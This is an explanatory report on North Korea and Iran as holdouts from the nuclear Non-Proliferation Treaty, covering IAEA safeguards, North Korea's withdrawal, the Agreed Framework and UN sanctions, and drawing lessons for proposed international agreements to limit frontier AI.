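# North Korea and Iran as nuclear holdouts, and what they suggest for AI agreements

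## The nuclear treaty, its inspectors and the AI agreements now proposed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Every member except five promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built the bomb. Iran remains a member. It accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in a 2015 deal and exceeded them after the United States quit the deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. North Korea and Iran are the two hardest cases in the treaty's recent history, and they now matter to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 a growing number of authors have called for an international agreement to limit AI, and many of them use the NPT as their model.

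### The bargain and its enforcement

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles and centres on a trade. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes (Article III). In exchange, they keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with a claim on other members' equipment and know-how. The members that already had weapons promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but with no deadline (Article VI).

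The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A country that tested later could join them only through an amendment that all five approved.

By the crudest measure, the number of nuclear-armed states, the treaty has done well. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud, a philanthropic grantmaker on nuclear security, recalls in the magazine Asterisk. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud gives the treaty only part of the credit and likens it to a white picket fence. In its early years France and China stayed outside, and several other absentees had active weapons programmes. The big exporters tightened their controls only in response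 to India's nuclear test in 1974, while Washington and Moscow put pressure on their own allies. Above all, Robichaud argues, most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided that they did not want the bomb. If that is right, the treaty's good record comes largely from countries that never put it under much strain, and is weaker evidence that it can stop a government determined to build a bomb.

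Enforcement against such a government starts with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on the agency's reporting rules, lays out the steps. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The 35-state Board then decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. It can call on the state to correct the breach, and it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can do little to punish a state beyond withdrawing its own technical help. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise the use of force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

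Those five are also the countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. So the governments allowed to keep their nuclear weapons also decide, each with a veto, what happens to a government that tries to get one.

Iran's case shows how slowly a finding of non-compliance can reach the Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and in June 2026 it called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (The Express Tribune, 2026). It referred the matter to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. This was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran's mission to the agency called the resolution political.

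Russia and China had no veto on the IAEA's Board of Governors. They had already lost a vote there in June 2024, when they alone voted against a resolution censuring Iran, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. In the Security Council, either country can veto a new resolution. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal foresaw this and included a procedure, known as snapback, to get around the veto, but it applied only to that deal and could only restore sanctions the Council had already passed.

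### What the inspectors look for

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, so inspectors can watch for their production.

Plutonium forms inside the fuel of a running reactor, and someone must chemically separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, before it can be used in a weapon. Inspectors therefore want to know which reactors exist, how long each has run, where every batch of spent fuel went, and whether anybody has a plant that could reprocess it. Uranium for a weapon must instead be enriched, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural level of less than one per cent. Power reactors need a few per cent and weapons about 90 per cent. The same plant can in principle produce both, so inspectors at an enrichment site check how much material goes in, how much comes out, and how enriched it is.

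This accounting, with its cameras, seals and visits, is called safeguards. In the basic version, a state declares its material and sites, and the agency checks the declaration, which can miss whatever the state leaves out. Robichaud notes that in the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the protocol widens what a state must declare and allows inspections at short notice and environmental sampling at undeclared sites. Iran signed it and applied it for a time, but never ratified it.

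The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can see the material. A state can therefore come close to having a weapon without breaking a rule. Arms-control specialists measure how close by estimating its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. The estimate depends on how much uranium the state holds, how enriched that uranium already is, and how much enrichment capacity the state can use.

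Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how long other governments need to detect the breakout and respond. Suppose that a country could break out in two months, that inspectors visit monthly, and that the Security Council takes three months to agree on a response. The inspectors would raise the alarm at least a month before the country finished, but the Council would still respond too late. If breakout took a year, the same inspections and the same Council might be fast enough. Much of the bargaining over Iran has been an attempt to gain that sort of margin.

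The number covers only the material. Building a working weapon takes longer, and experts disagree about how much longer. The number also assumes that the state would use plants the inspectors know about. The Stimson Center considers this assumption the more serious problem, and writes that the greatest risks lie in what states conceal. In Syria, for example, the IAEA confirmed undeclared nuclear material at Al Kibar only after Israel had destroyed the reactor there in a 2007 air strike.

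Inspectors also depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. An inspector who seals a container in March and finds the seal intact in September can trust the March measurement. If the seals and cameras are gone for a year, the IAEA has to measure everything again, and even a full recount cannot rule out that somebody made extra material during the gap and moved it elsewhere. The agency now has such a gap in Iran. Gauquelin and Zappei report that it has had no access to key Iranian sites since the attacks on them began, and the Stimson Center says that the strikes damaged the plants and left new uncertainty about where the enriched uranium is and what state it is in.

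### Three kinds of holdout

From here on, "holdout" means a state that refuses to join an agreement, leaves it, or stays in and breaks or evades its rules. The nuclear treaty has had all three kinds, and the legal position differs for each.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. All three have nuclear weapons, but they did not break the treaty by getting them, because it binds only states that have joined. The 1967 cut-off prevents them from joining now as recognised weapon states, so they would have to disarm first.

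North Korea left the treaty, whose Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and has tested nuclear weapons several times since.

Iran stayed in the treaty, and the Board has twice found it non-compliant. The first finding came in a September 2005 resolution, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that cited Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement. For inspectors, this was the best of the three situations, at least until the bombing, because a member has to let them in and they have a standard to judge it by.

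A state can move from one kind to another. North Korea was a member in breach before it left the treaty, and Iran may follow. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided to leave. The Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported his statement on 23 November, citing Iran's Fars news agency. As of late November the leadership had not made that decision.

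### Why AI enters, and where diplomacy stands

In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined an international agency for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a treaty on the specialised chips that train them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set amount of computation. Both follow the nuclear example because training a frontier model takes a great many scarce chips in large, power-hungry buildings, and these seem countable in the way uranium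 is.

In 2023, Robichaud doubted that the likeness was very close. The IAEA can do its job because people broadly agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities lead towards a bomb. No such consensus exists about AI, where a civilian system might worry safety researchers as much as a military one.

Robichaud says the nuclear regime took three decades to harden, and needed the shocks of India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 to do so. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that weak initial rules can be strengthened. Belfield also expects the new institutions to take years or decades. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Being able to strengthen rules after failures is reassuring only if the first failures are survivable and there is time to learn from them.

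No binding agreement to limit frontier AI exists as of early December 2026. In September, US and Chinese officials agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington the same week and reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though they agreed to set up a safety channel. The White House said that both would speak of "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

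Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most definite result was a statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The presidents are next due to meet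 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Six governments support Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency released on 9 November. They are Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Nichols (2026) in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the version on the Government of the Netherlands' site, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies promise shutdown mechanisms, and the Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate". But it has no deadlines or common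 risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks effective enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint is fair, but enforcement would first require rules that an inspector could check, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a signatory had broken the Call as written.

Suppose the large powers agreed on real limits on AI and most other countries signed. A determined state could still hold out. It might never join, and train whatever models it likes. It might sign, learn what it can, and leave on three months' notice. Or it might stay in, admit inspectors to some of its data centres and keep quiet about another. In each case, somebody has to notice in time. Governments with conflicting interests then have to change the holdout's mind or limit what it can do, while the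 members that complied decide whether to keep complying. Governments have been trying to do this with North Korea and Iran for more than thirty years.

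## North Korea's entry into the treaty and its withdrawal, 1985 to 2003

North Korea joined the NPT because it wanted power stations. Its nuclear programme had begun with Soviet help in the late 1950s, and in 1979 it started a second phase on its own at Yongbyon, north of the capital. The main item was a small five-megawatt reactor, which started up in 1986. It burned natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, so North Korea could fuel it from its own mines without enriching the uranium. Around 1987 North Korea began building a large plant nearby to reprocess spent fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's formal name).

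North Korea's five-megawatt reactor could add little to the national grid. The country also wanted large light-water reactors, the standard type of power reactor, but the Soviet Union would supply them only to a member of the treaty. Under American pressure, the Soviet Union offered four and hoped that inspections would follow, according to Peh and Park's *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026). North Korea joined on 12 December 1985. A report by its state news agency, KCNA (2003), confirms the Soviet condition but puts the number of reactors at three. The project got no further than a land survey, and the Soviet Union built none of the reactors.

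North Korea took more than six years after joining the treaty to bring a safeguards agreement into force, though the treaty gives new members 18 months from the start of negotiations. It first wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and promise not to use such weapons against the North. The United States withdrew the weapons in 1991, and in January 1992 it called off Team Spirit, its yearly military exercise with South Korea. Russia threatened to cut off arms sales, oil and nuclear fuel. North Korea signed the agreement that January, and it took effect on 10 April 1992. The historian Sergey Radchenko, whom Peh and Park quote, thinks the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, meant to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible". The delay also let North Korea run the Yongbyon reactor for six years without inspectors.

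### What the samples showed

In May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its first inventory. It declared the reprocessing plant as the Radiochemical Laboratory and said that technicians had separated plutonium there once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. The inventory also listed two much bigger graphite reactors under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts. Peh and Park cite an estimate that the 50-megawatt reactor alone could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

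Inspectors could check North Korea's account of 1990 by analysing its plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The share of another isotope, plutonium-240, rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. The inspectors took samples from the waste and from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. The samples pointed to three rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991.

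The plutonium and the waste also did not match, although they supposedly came from the same operation. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that they were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be other waste that matched the declared plutonium, and more plutonium that matched the declared waste.

The size of the hidden stock is less certain than later accounts suggest. Peh and Park report that IAEA officials estimated it at 7 to 14 kilograms, perhaps enough for one or two bombs. But Blix told the Council that the waste analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms, so that estimate presumably relies on assumptions about how much fuel the reactor could have supplied. The samples proved that the declaration was false, but not that North Korea already had enough for a bomb.

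To find out, the inspectors needed the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Somebody had covered one with earth, removed the road and planted trees. The other was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. Their hosts had told them it had one storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since buried.

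North Korea replied that both sites were military. After months of informal requests, the IAEA demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first time it had used its right to visit a site that a state had not declared. North Korea refused. KCNA's defence of the refusal deserves some weight. The pictures came from the United States, which North Korea regarded as its opponent in an unfinished war, and inspections based on them would have let an enemy choose which military sites to open. Blix answered that a state cannot exclude a site from inspection by calling it military when there is evidence of nuclear waste there, and that the agency could arrange the visit to protect legitimate secrets.

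### The first withdrawal notice

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing the resumption of the Team Spirit military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most of the Council was ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. The resolution of 11 May therefore only called on North Korea to comply. It passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations document. American diplomats then opened direct talks. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in a joint statement with the United States, which promised not to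 use or threaten force.

North Korea now claimed a "unique status", partly inside the treaty and partly outside it. It let inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their cameras but refused full inspections. By December 1993 Blix was reporting that such visits no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

North Korea had always said that the fuel in its small reactor was the original load, which would mean the reactor could have supplied little spent fuel for reprocessing. If operators had secretly replaced the load in earlier years, a whole core's worth of plutonium might be missing. Measurements on the rods could have settled the question, but in May 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor so hastily, and in such a way, that inspectors could not make them. The IAEA lost its best remaining evidence and has never been able to verify the 1992 inventory.

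In June the Board suspended most technical help, and North Korea left the agency, though not the treaty. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, but decided against a strike because of the harm a war might do. Former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that month and defused the crisis. Negotiations followed, and on 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

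### The Agreed Framework, term by term

Under the deal, North Korea would give up its existing reactors in return for two of a less dangerous type. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the new reactors and supply fuel oil in the meantime. The NTI, a Washington research group, lists 2003 as the target date for both reactors. The table shows the main promises and what became of them.

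| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel fabrication plant and the two unfinished reactors | The freeze held until December 2002, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout |
| North Korea eventually dismantles them | It never began |
| North Korea comes into full compliance with safeguards before the key nuclear parts of the new reactors arrive | It never did, and it refused even to discuss the programme of work the IAEA proposed |
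| The United States arranges two light-water reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in total | KEDO signed the supply contract almost eight months late, in December 1995. Builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002. KEDO suspended work in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006 |
| The United States supplies 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year | Oil arrived, though in irregular shipments by KCNA's account, until KEDO stopped it from December 2002 |
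| Both sides reduce barriers to trade and finance within three months | Washington lifted a few restrictions at first and announced a wider easing only in September 1999 |
| The United States gives formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | KCNA maintains that it never gave them |
| Both sides move towards full political relations | They never established them |

The timetable was the most fragile part of the deal. North Korea did not have to open fully to inspection until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, which it took to mean after the turbines and generators had arrived. The nuclear components could be delivered only after the IAEA was satisfied about North Korea's original nuclear inventory. In September 2000 the agency estimated that checking the inventory would take three to four years. KEDO planned to deliver the first nuclear components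 in mid-2005, so inspectors had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to meet that date.

By August 2002 the inspectors had not started work, and American officials insisted that North Korea let them in. North Korea replied that it was not yet obliged to, and that the inspections would already have happened if the United States had built the reactors on time. Both governments could cite the text of the agreement to support their position. Even if nobody had cheated, the reactors might well have stood half built for years while inspectors examined old records and waste.

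### The collapse, October 2002 to January 2003

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials, in talks earlier that month with Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly, had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Enrichment did not require any of the plants covered by the freeze. In a report the following January, KCNA dismissed the charge as baseless. The IAEA sent two faxes asking for information and offering talks, but North Korea did not reply to either.

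On 14 November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil shipments, starting with December's. KCNA complained about late oil and broken promises, but conceded that the oil was the only commitment the United States had still been honouring. On 12 December North Korea told the agency that it was ending the freeze because the oil had stopped. Ten days later it began to cut the seals and disable the cameras. According to the Arms Control Association, it ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. The monitoring had lasted eight years.

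On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. Its *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) blamed American hostility, in particular President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech and what it described as plans for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also said that North Korea had no intention of making nuclear weapons and that its activities "at this stage" would be peaceful.

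### One day's notice

To withdraw from the NPT under Article X, a member must give three months' notice to all the other members and the Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject that the member cites as its reason for leaving.

North Korea said that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice one day before the three-month notice period ended, and it argued that the suspension had only paused that period.

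Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, rejected North Korea's position in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. They argued that if North Korea was reviving its old notice, it also had to rely on the old reasons, which were a kind of military exercise that had been held many times before and a complaint about inspectors. They considered neither an extraordinary event related to the spread of nuclear weapons. In their view, the "axis of evil" and the alleged attack plans were new reasons that required a new notice and a full three-month notice period.

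Bunn and Timerbaev also argue from the withdrawal clause's history that its drafters meant other governments to judge a country's reasons for leaving. The drafters took most of the clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but added requirements that the notice go to the Security Council and include reasons. Brazil objected that this would make it harder to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that it would, but defended the change by citing the Council's responsibility for peace.

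The law professor Frederic Kirgis was less sure. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003), he pointed out that the clause applies when the member itself "decides" that its interests are in jeopardy. Other governments may think the decision absurd or dishonest, but the treaty gives nobody the authority to rule on whether it was made in good faith. A short notice period also does not necessarily cancel a withdrawal. The departing member promises to give notice, and a state harmed by a breach of that promise might at most claim compensation.

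Bunn and Timerbaev better explain what the treaty's drafters wanted, while Kirgis better explains what another government could do about a withdrawal. By 2005 even the United States was calling withdrawal a sovereign right, apparently for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev thought this was inconsistent with its position when it negotiated the treaty. All three agree that the Security Council can act against a threat to peace whether or not the withdrawal was lawful. An exit clause in an AI agreement would raise the same question of who, if anyone, judges a departing member's reasons.

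The treaty's members have never settled North Korea's status. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reports a generally held view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. But neither the members, nor the three governments that keep the treaty's official text, nor the Security Council have issued an agreed statement. The IAEA says it cannot decide because it is not a party to the treaty. Either answer is awkward, because North Korea either left while already in breach and kept its plants and spent fuel, or is still a member, with nuclear weapons and no inspectors.

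North Korea's status under the treaty is still disputed. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference reaffirmed that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, rejected the resolution (The Korea Times, *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force*, 2026). Later that month a vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed, both physically and legally (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

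Several governments proposed stricter withdrawal rules after 2003. Germany wanted to bar withdrawal by any state in non-compliance. France wanted departing members to return what other countries had supplied while they were members. The French rule would have recovered little from North Korea, which had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of the uranium itself, as Bunn and Rhinelander note. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, prefers agreements tied to particular plants, which would stay in force after a state left the treaty. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, wants states to sign them before receiving sensitive technology, because a government that has just expelled inspectors cannot be expected to sign one. Such agreements would close a legal gap, but they would not get inspectors into a plant if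 the government refused to admit them.

### The Security Council in 2003

The three months' notice exists partly to give the Security Council time to respond. Even if the later date for the withdrawal is used, the Council did not act before the notice period ended.

The IAEA's Board found North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council passed the IAEA's letter to its experts for study, according to UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*. In January, North Korea's UN ambassador had told reporters that the country would treat sanctions as a declaration of war (United Nations, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2003).

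The Council discussed the matter on 9 April, the day before the three months were up. The United States wanted a statement condemning the withdrawal and the restart of the reactor. China and Russia opposed it for fear of making the crisis worse, RFE/RL (2003) reported. VOA quoted the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, as saying that "condemnations will not help" without direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. The Council's president told reporters that members were concerned and would follow developments. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, called this "an acceptable outcome" (Lederer, 2003, *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*).

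According to Goldschmidt, China said it feared that harsh sanctions could bring down the North Korean government, send hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border, and lead to a united Korea allied to the United States. As an alternative to sanctions, China hosted talks that grew to include both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. At those talks in September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in return for aid and security guarantees.

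North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within five days. Goldschmidt counts the sanctions as the Council's first legally binding action on North Korea's nuclear programme, more than thirteen years after the IAEA first reported the case.

### Was the Framework a success thrown away?

One reading of these years is that the Framework held back North Korea's plutonium production for eight years and the Bush administration then discarded the agreement. The evidence on plutonium is strong. The small reactor and the reprocessing plant stood idle under IAEA monitoring from late 1994 to December 2002, and work stopped on the larger reactors. If the 50-megawatt reactor had been completed and run for five years at the estimated rate, it would have produced 200 to 250 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 25 to 50 warheads. Few later measures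 against North Korea have had a comparable effect.

There is also support for the opposing reading, that the United States and its partners paid for a freeze while North Korea built a second programme. Peh and Park treat the enrichment effort as fact and explain why the inspectors missed it. Under the Framework, inspectors could work only at Yongbyon and the unfinished reactor at Taechon until much of the light-water project was complete. The IAEA had looked for undeclared material in 1992 and 1993, but from 1994 its job was to confirm that known plants stayed shut, and it had no authority to look for centrifuges elsewhere. The freeze also left the spent fuel the reactor had already produced in the country, so North Korea still had those fuel rods when it announced in early 2003 that it would reprocess them.

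These readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, since one is mostly about plutonium and the other about uranium. They do conflict over how the United States should have responded in November 2002, once it had concluded that North Korea was enriching uranium. Stopping the oil punished the violation, but it also removed North Korea's main reason to keep its plutonium plants closed, when nothing else was keeping them closed. The response to a suspected uranium programme of unclear size therefore led to the restart of a plutonium programme that inspectors had under control. By 2005 North Korea was saying that it had made weapons from the plutonium.

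That favours the first reading, but with a serious reservation, because nobody can show that North Korea would have given up enrichment if the oil shipments had continued. It might have kept both the oil and the centrifuges, and built a bomb later with enriched uranium. Still, continuing the deal while demanding inspections beyond Yongbyon would at least have kept the plutonium under seal during the dispute.

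### Detection without enforcement

Peh and Park argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by how well they detect violations, since neither can force anyone to comply. They therefore think people draw the wrong lesson from the case when they call it a failure of the treaty. They divide detection into screening (learning from what a state will and will not sign), monitoring (collecting data) and verification (checking the state's declarations and pursuing anything that does not fit).

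Peh and Park's case is convincing on the plutonium. North Korea had prepared for the inspectors, but they took samples where they were allowed to and caught a false declaration. The Board found North Korea non-compliant eleven months after receiving the country's inventory. The Security Council could then act on the work of an international body instead of having to trust American intelligence. Peh and Park also credit the finding with making the Agreed Framework possible, since it gave Washington grounds to negotiate and to seek support from others.

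Still, detection had more gaps than their verdict suggests. The reprocessing took place between 1989 and 1991, before inspectors had the right to look for it, and the IAEA never established how much plutonium it produced. American satellites revealed the waste sites. The IAEA missed the enrichment programme because of the limits in the Framework, and the programme came to light through an American accusation. Other governments also learned little from screening, because North Korea joined the treaty to get reactors, so its signature was poor evidence of how it meant to use them.

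The distinction between detecting a violation and enforcing the treaty is most useful for explaining 1993, when enforcement failed. The Security Council had good evidence that year, nearly a decade before North Korea expelled the inspectors and more than thirteen years before it tested a bomb. Better samples would not have changed China's view that pressuring North Korea was riskier than waiting, or made a war over Yongbyon less destructive.

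## Sanctions on North Korea since 2006

Between 2006 and 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously passed ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea, with China and Russia voting for every one. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), the Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, readmit inspectors, and abandon its nuclear weapons and programme in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". North Korea has not met any of these demands.

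### How the list grew

The UN Security Council's first sanctions on North Korea were narrow. Resolution 1718, of October 2006, banned trade in heavy weapons and in goods for the nuclear and missile programmes, froze the assets of named people and companies, and stopped sales of luxury goods. The Council meant to hurt the weapons programme and the leadership while sparing everyone else.

The ban came late for uranium enrichment. *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) reports that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had already supplied North Korea with centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in exchange for missiles. It also cites customs data on centrifuge components that North Korea imported in the early 2000s. North Korea therefore had a working design and at least some of the parts by 2006.

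The Council then added a layer after each nuclear test, and in 2017 after long-range missile tests as well.

| Resolution | What prompted it | What it added | What it was meant to cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries | Supplies for the programme, comforts for the elite |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | A ban on nearly all arms exports, cargo inspections, a panel of experts | Income from weapons sales |
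| 2087 and 2094 (January and March 2013) | A satellite launch and the third test | Limits on banking and on carrying bulk cash | Payment for banned goods |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test | Inspection of all cargo, limits on coal and iron, a ban on gold and rare earths | Mineral income |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | A yearly cap on coal exports, a ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc | More mineral income |
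| 2356 and 2371 (June and August 2017) | Missile tests | More names on the blacklist, then full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood | The largest remaining exports |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | A ban on textile exports, a first cap on oil, no new permits for workers abroad | Factory income, wages and fuel |
| 2397 (December 2017) | A long-range missile test | Tighter oil caps, a ban on importing machinery and vehicles, all workers home within two years | Most of what was left |

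Until 2016, the UN Security Council mostly banned goods that a weapons programme could use. It then began targeting North Korea's foreign income in general, on the theory that a government short of money would have to choose between nuclear weapons and the economy.

Resolution 2270, which imposed the first restrictions on North Korea's coal exports, left a large loophole. Countries could still buy coal if the trade served people's livelihoods, and China's purchases rose by about 15 per cent in 2016. The Security Council replaced the exemption with a cap in November 2016 and with a complete ban in August 2017.

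The sanctions never cut off North Korea's oil. Resolution 2397 allows it to import 500,000 barrels of refined products and four million barrels of crude a year. China was already thought to be sending roughly that much crude by pipeline, so the cap mostly held the supply at its existing level. China still feared that the North Korean state might collapse.

### What happened to trade

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so the South Korean trade agency KOTRA compiles them from other countries' records. By its count, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 per cent. Few sanctions have cut a country's legal exports by this much in two years.

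Imports fell much less than exports, from about $3.7 billion to $2.6 billion. In 2018, North Korea spent roughly $2.4 billion more on imports than it officially earned from exports. Reserves or Chinese credit may have covered part of the gap, but a good deal of the country's real income was not in the customs records.

In January 2020 the government closed its borders against Covid-19, and total recorded trade that year fell below $1 billion, less than a third of the 2018 level. The closure restricted trade more severely than Security Council sanctions ever had, but the government kept building enrichment plants throughout.

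### Ships, shells and the end of the expert panel

The simplest way around the sanctions was to transfer cargo between ships at sea. A tanker, often with its tracking transponder off, would meet a North Korean ship in open water and pump fuel across. North Korean coal went out the same way. Neither cargo passed through a foreign port under a North Korean name, so customs officers had no North Korean shipment to stop. The UN's panel of experts, which tracked such evasion, reported a sharp rise in these transfers in early 2019.

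The transfers depended on lax government enforcement. Most of the traffic used waters near China, and most of the buyers and brokers were within reach of Chinese or Russian police. China and Russia had both voted for the bans, but from 2019 they argued for sanctions relief, and in May 2022 they vetoed a new resolution after further missile tests. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, found that banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia.

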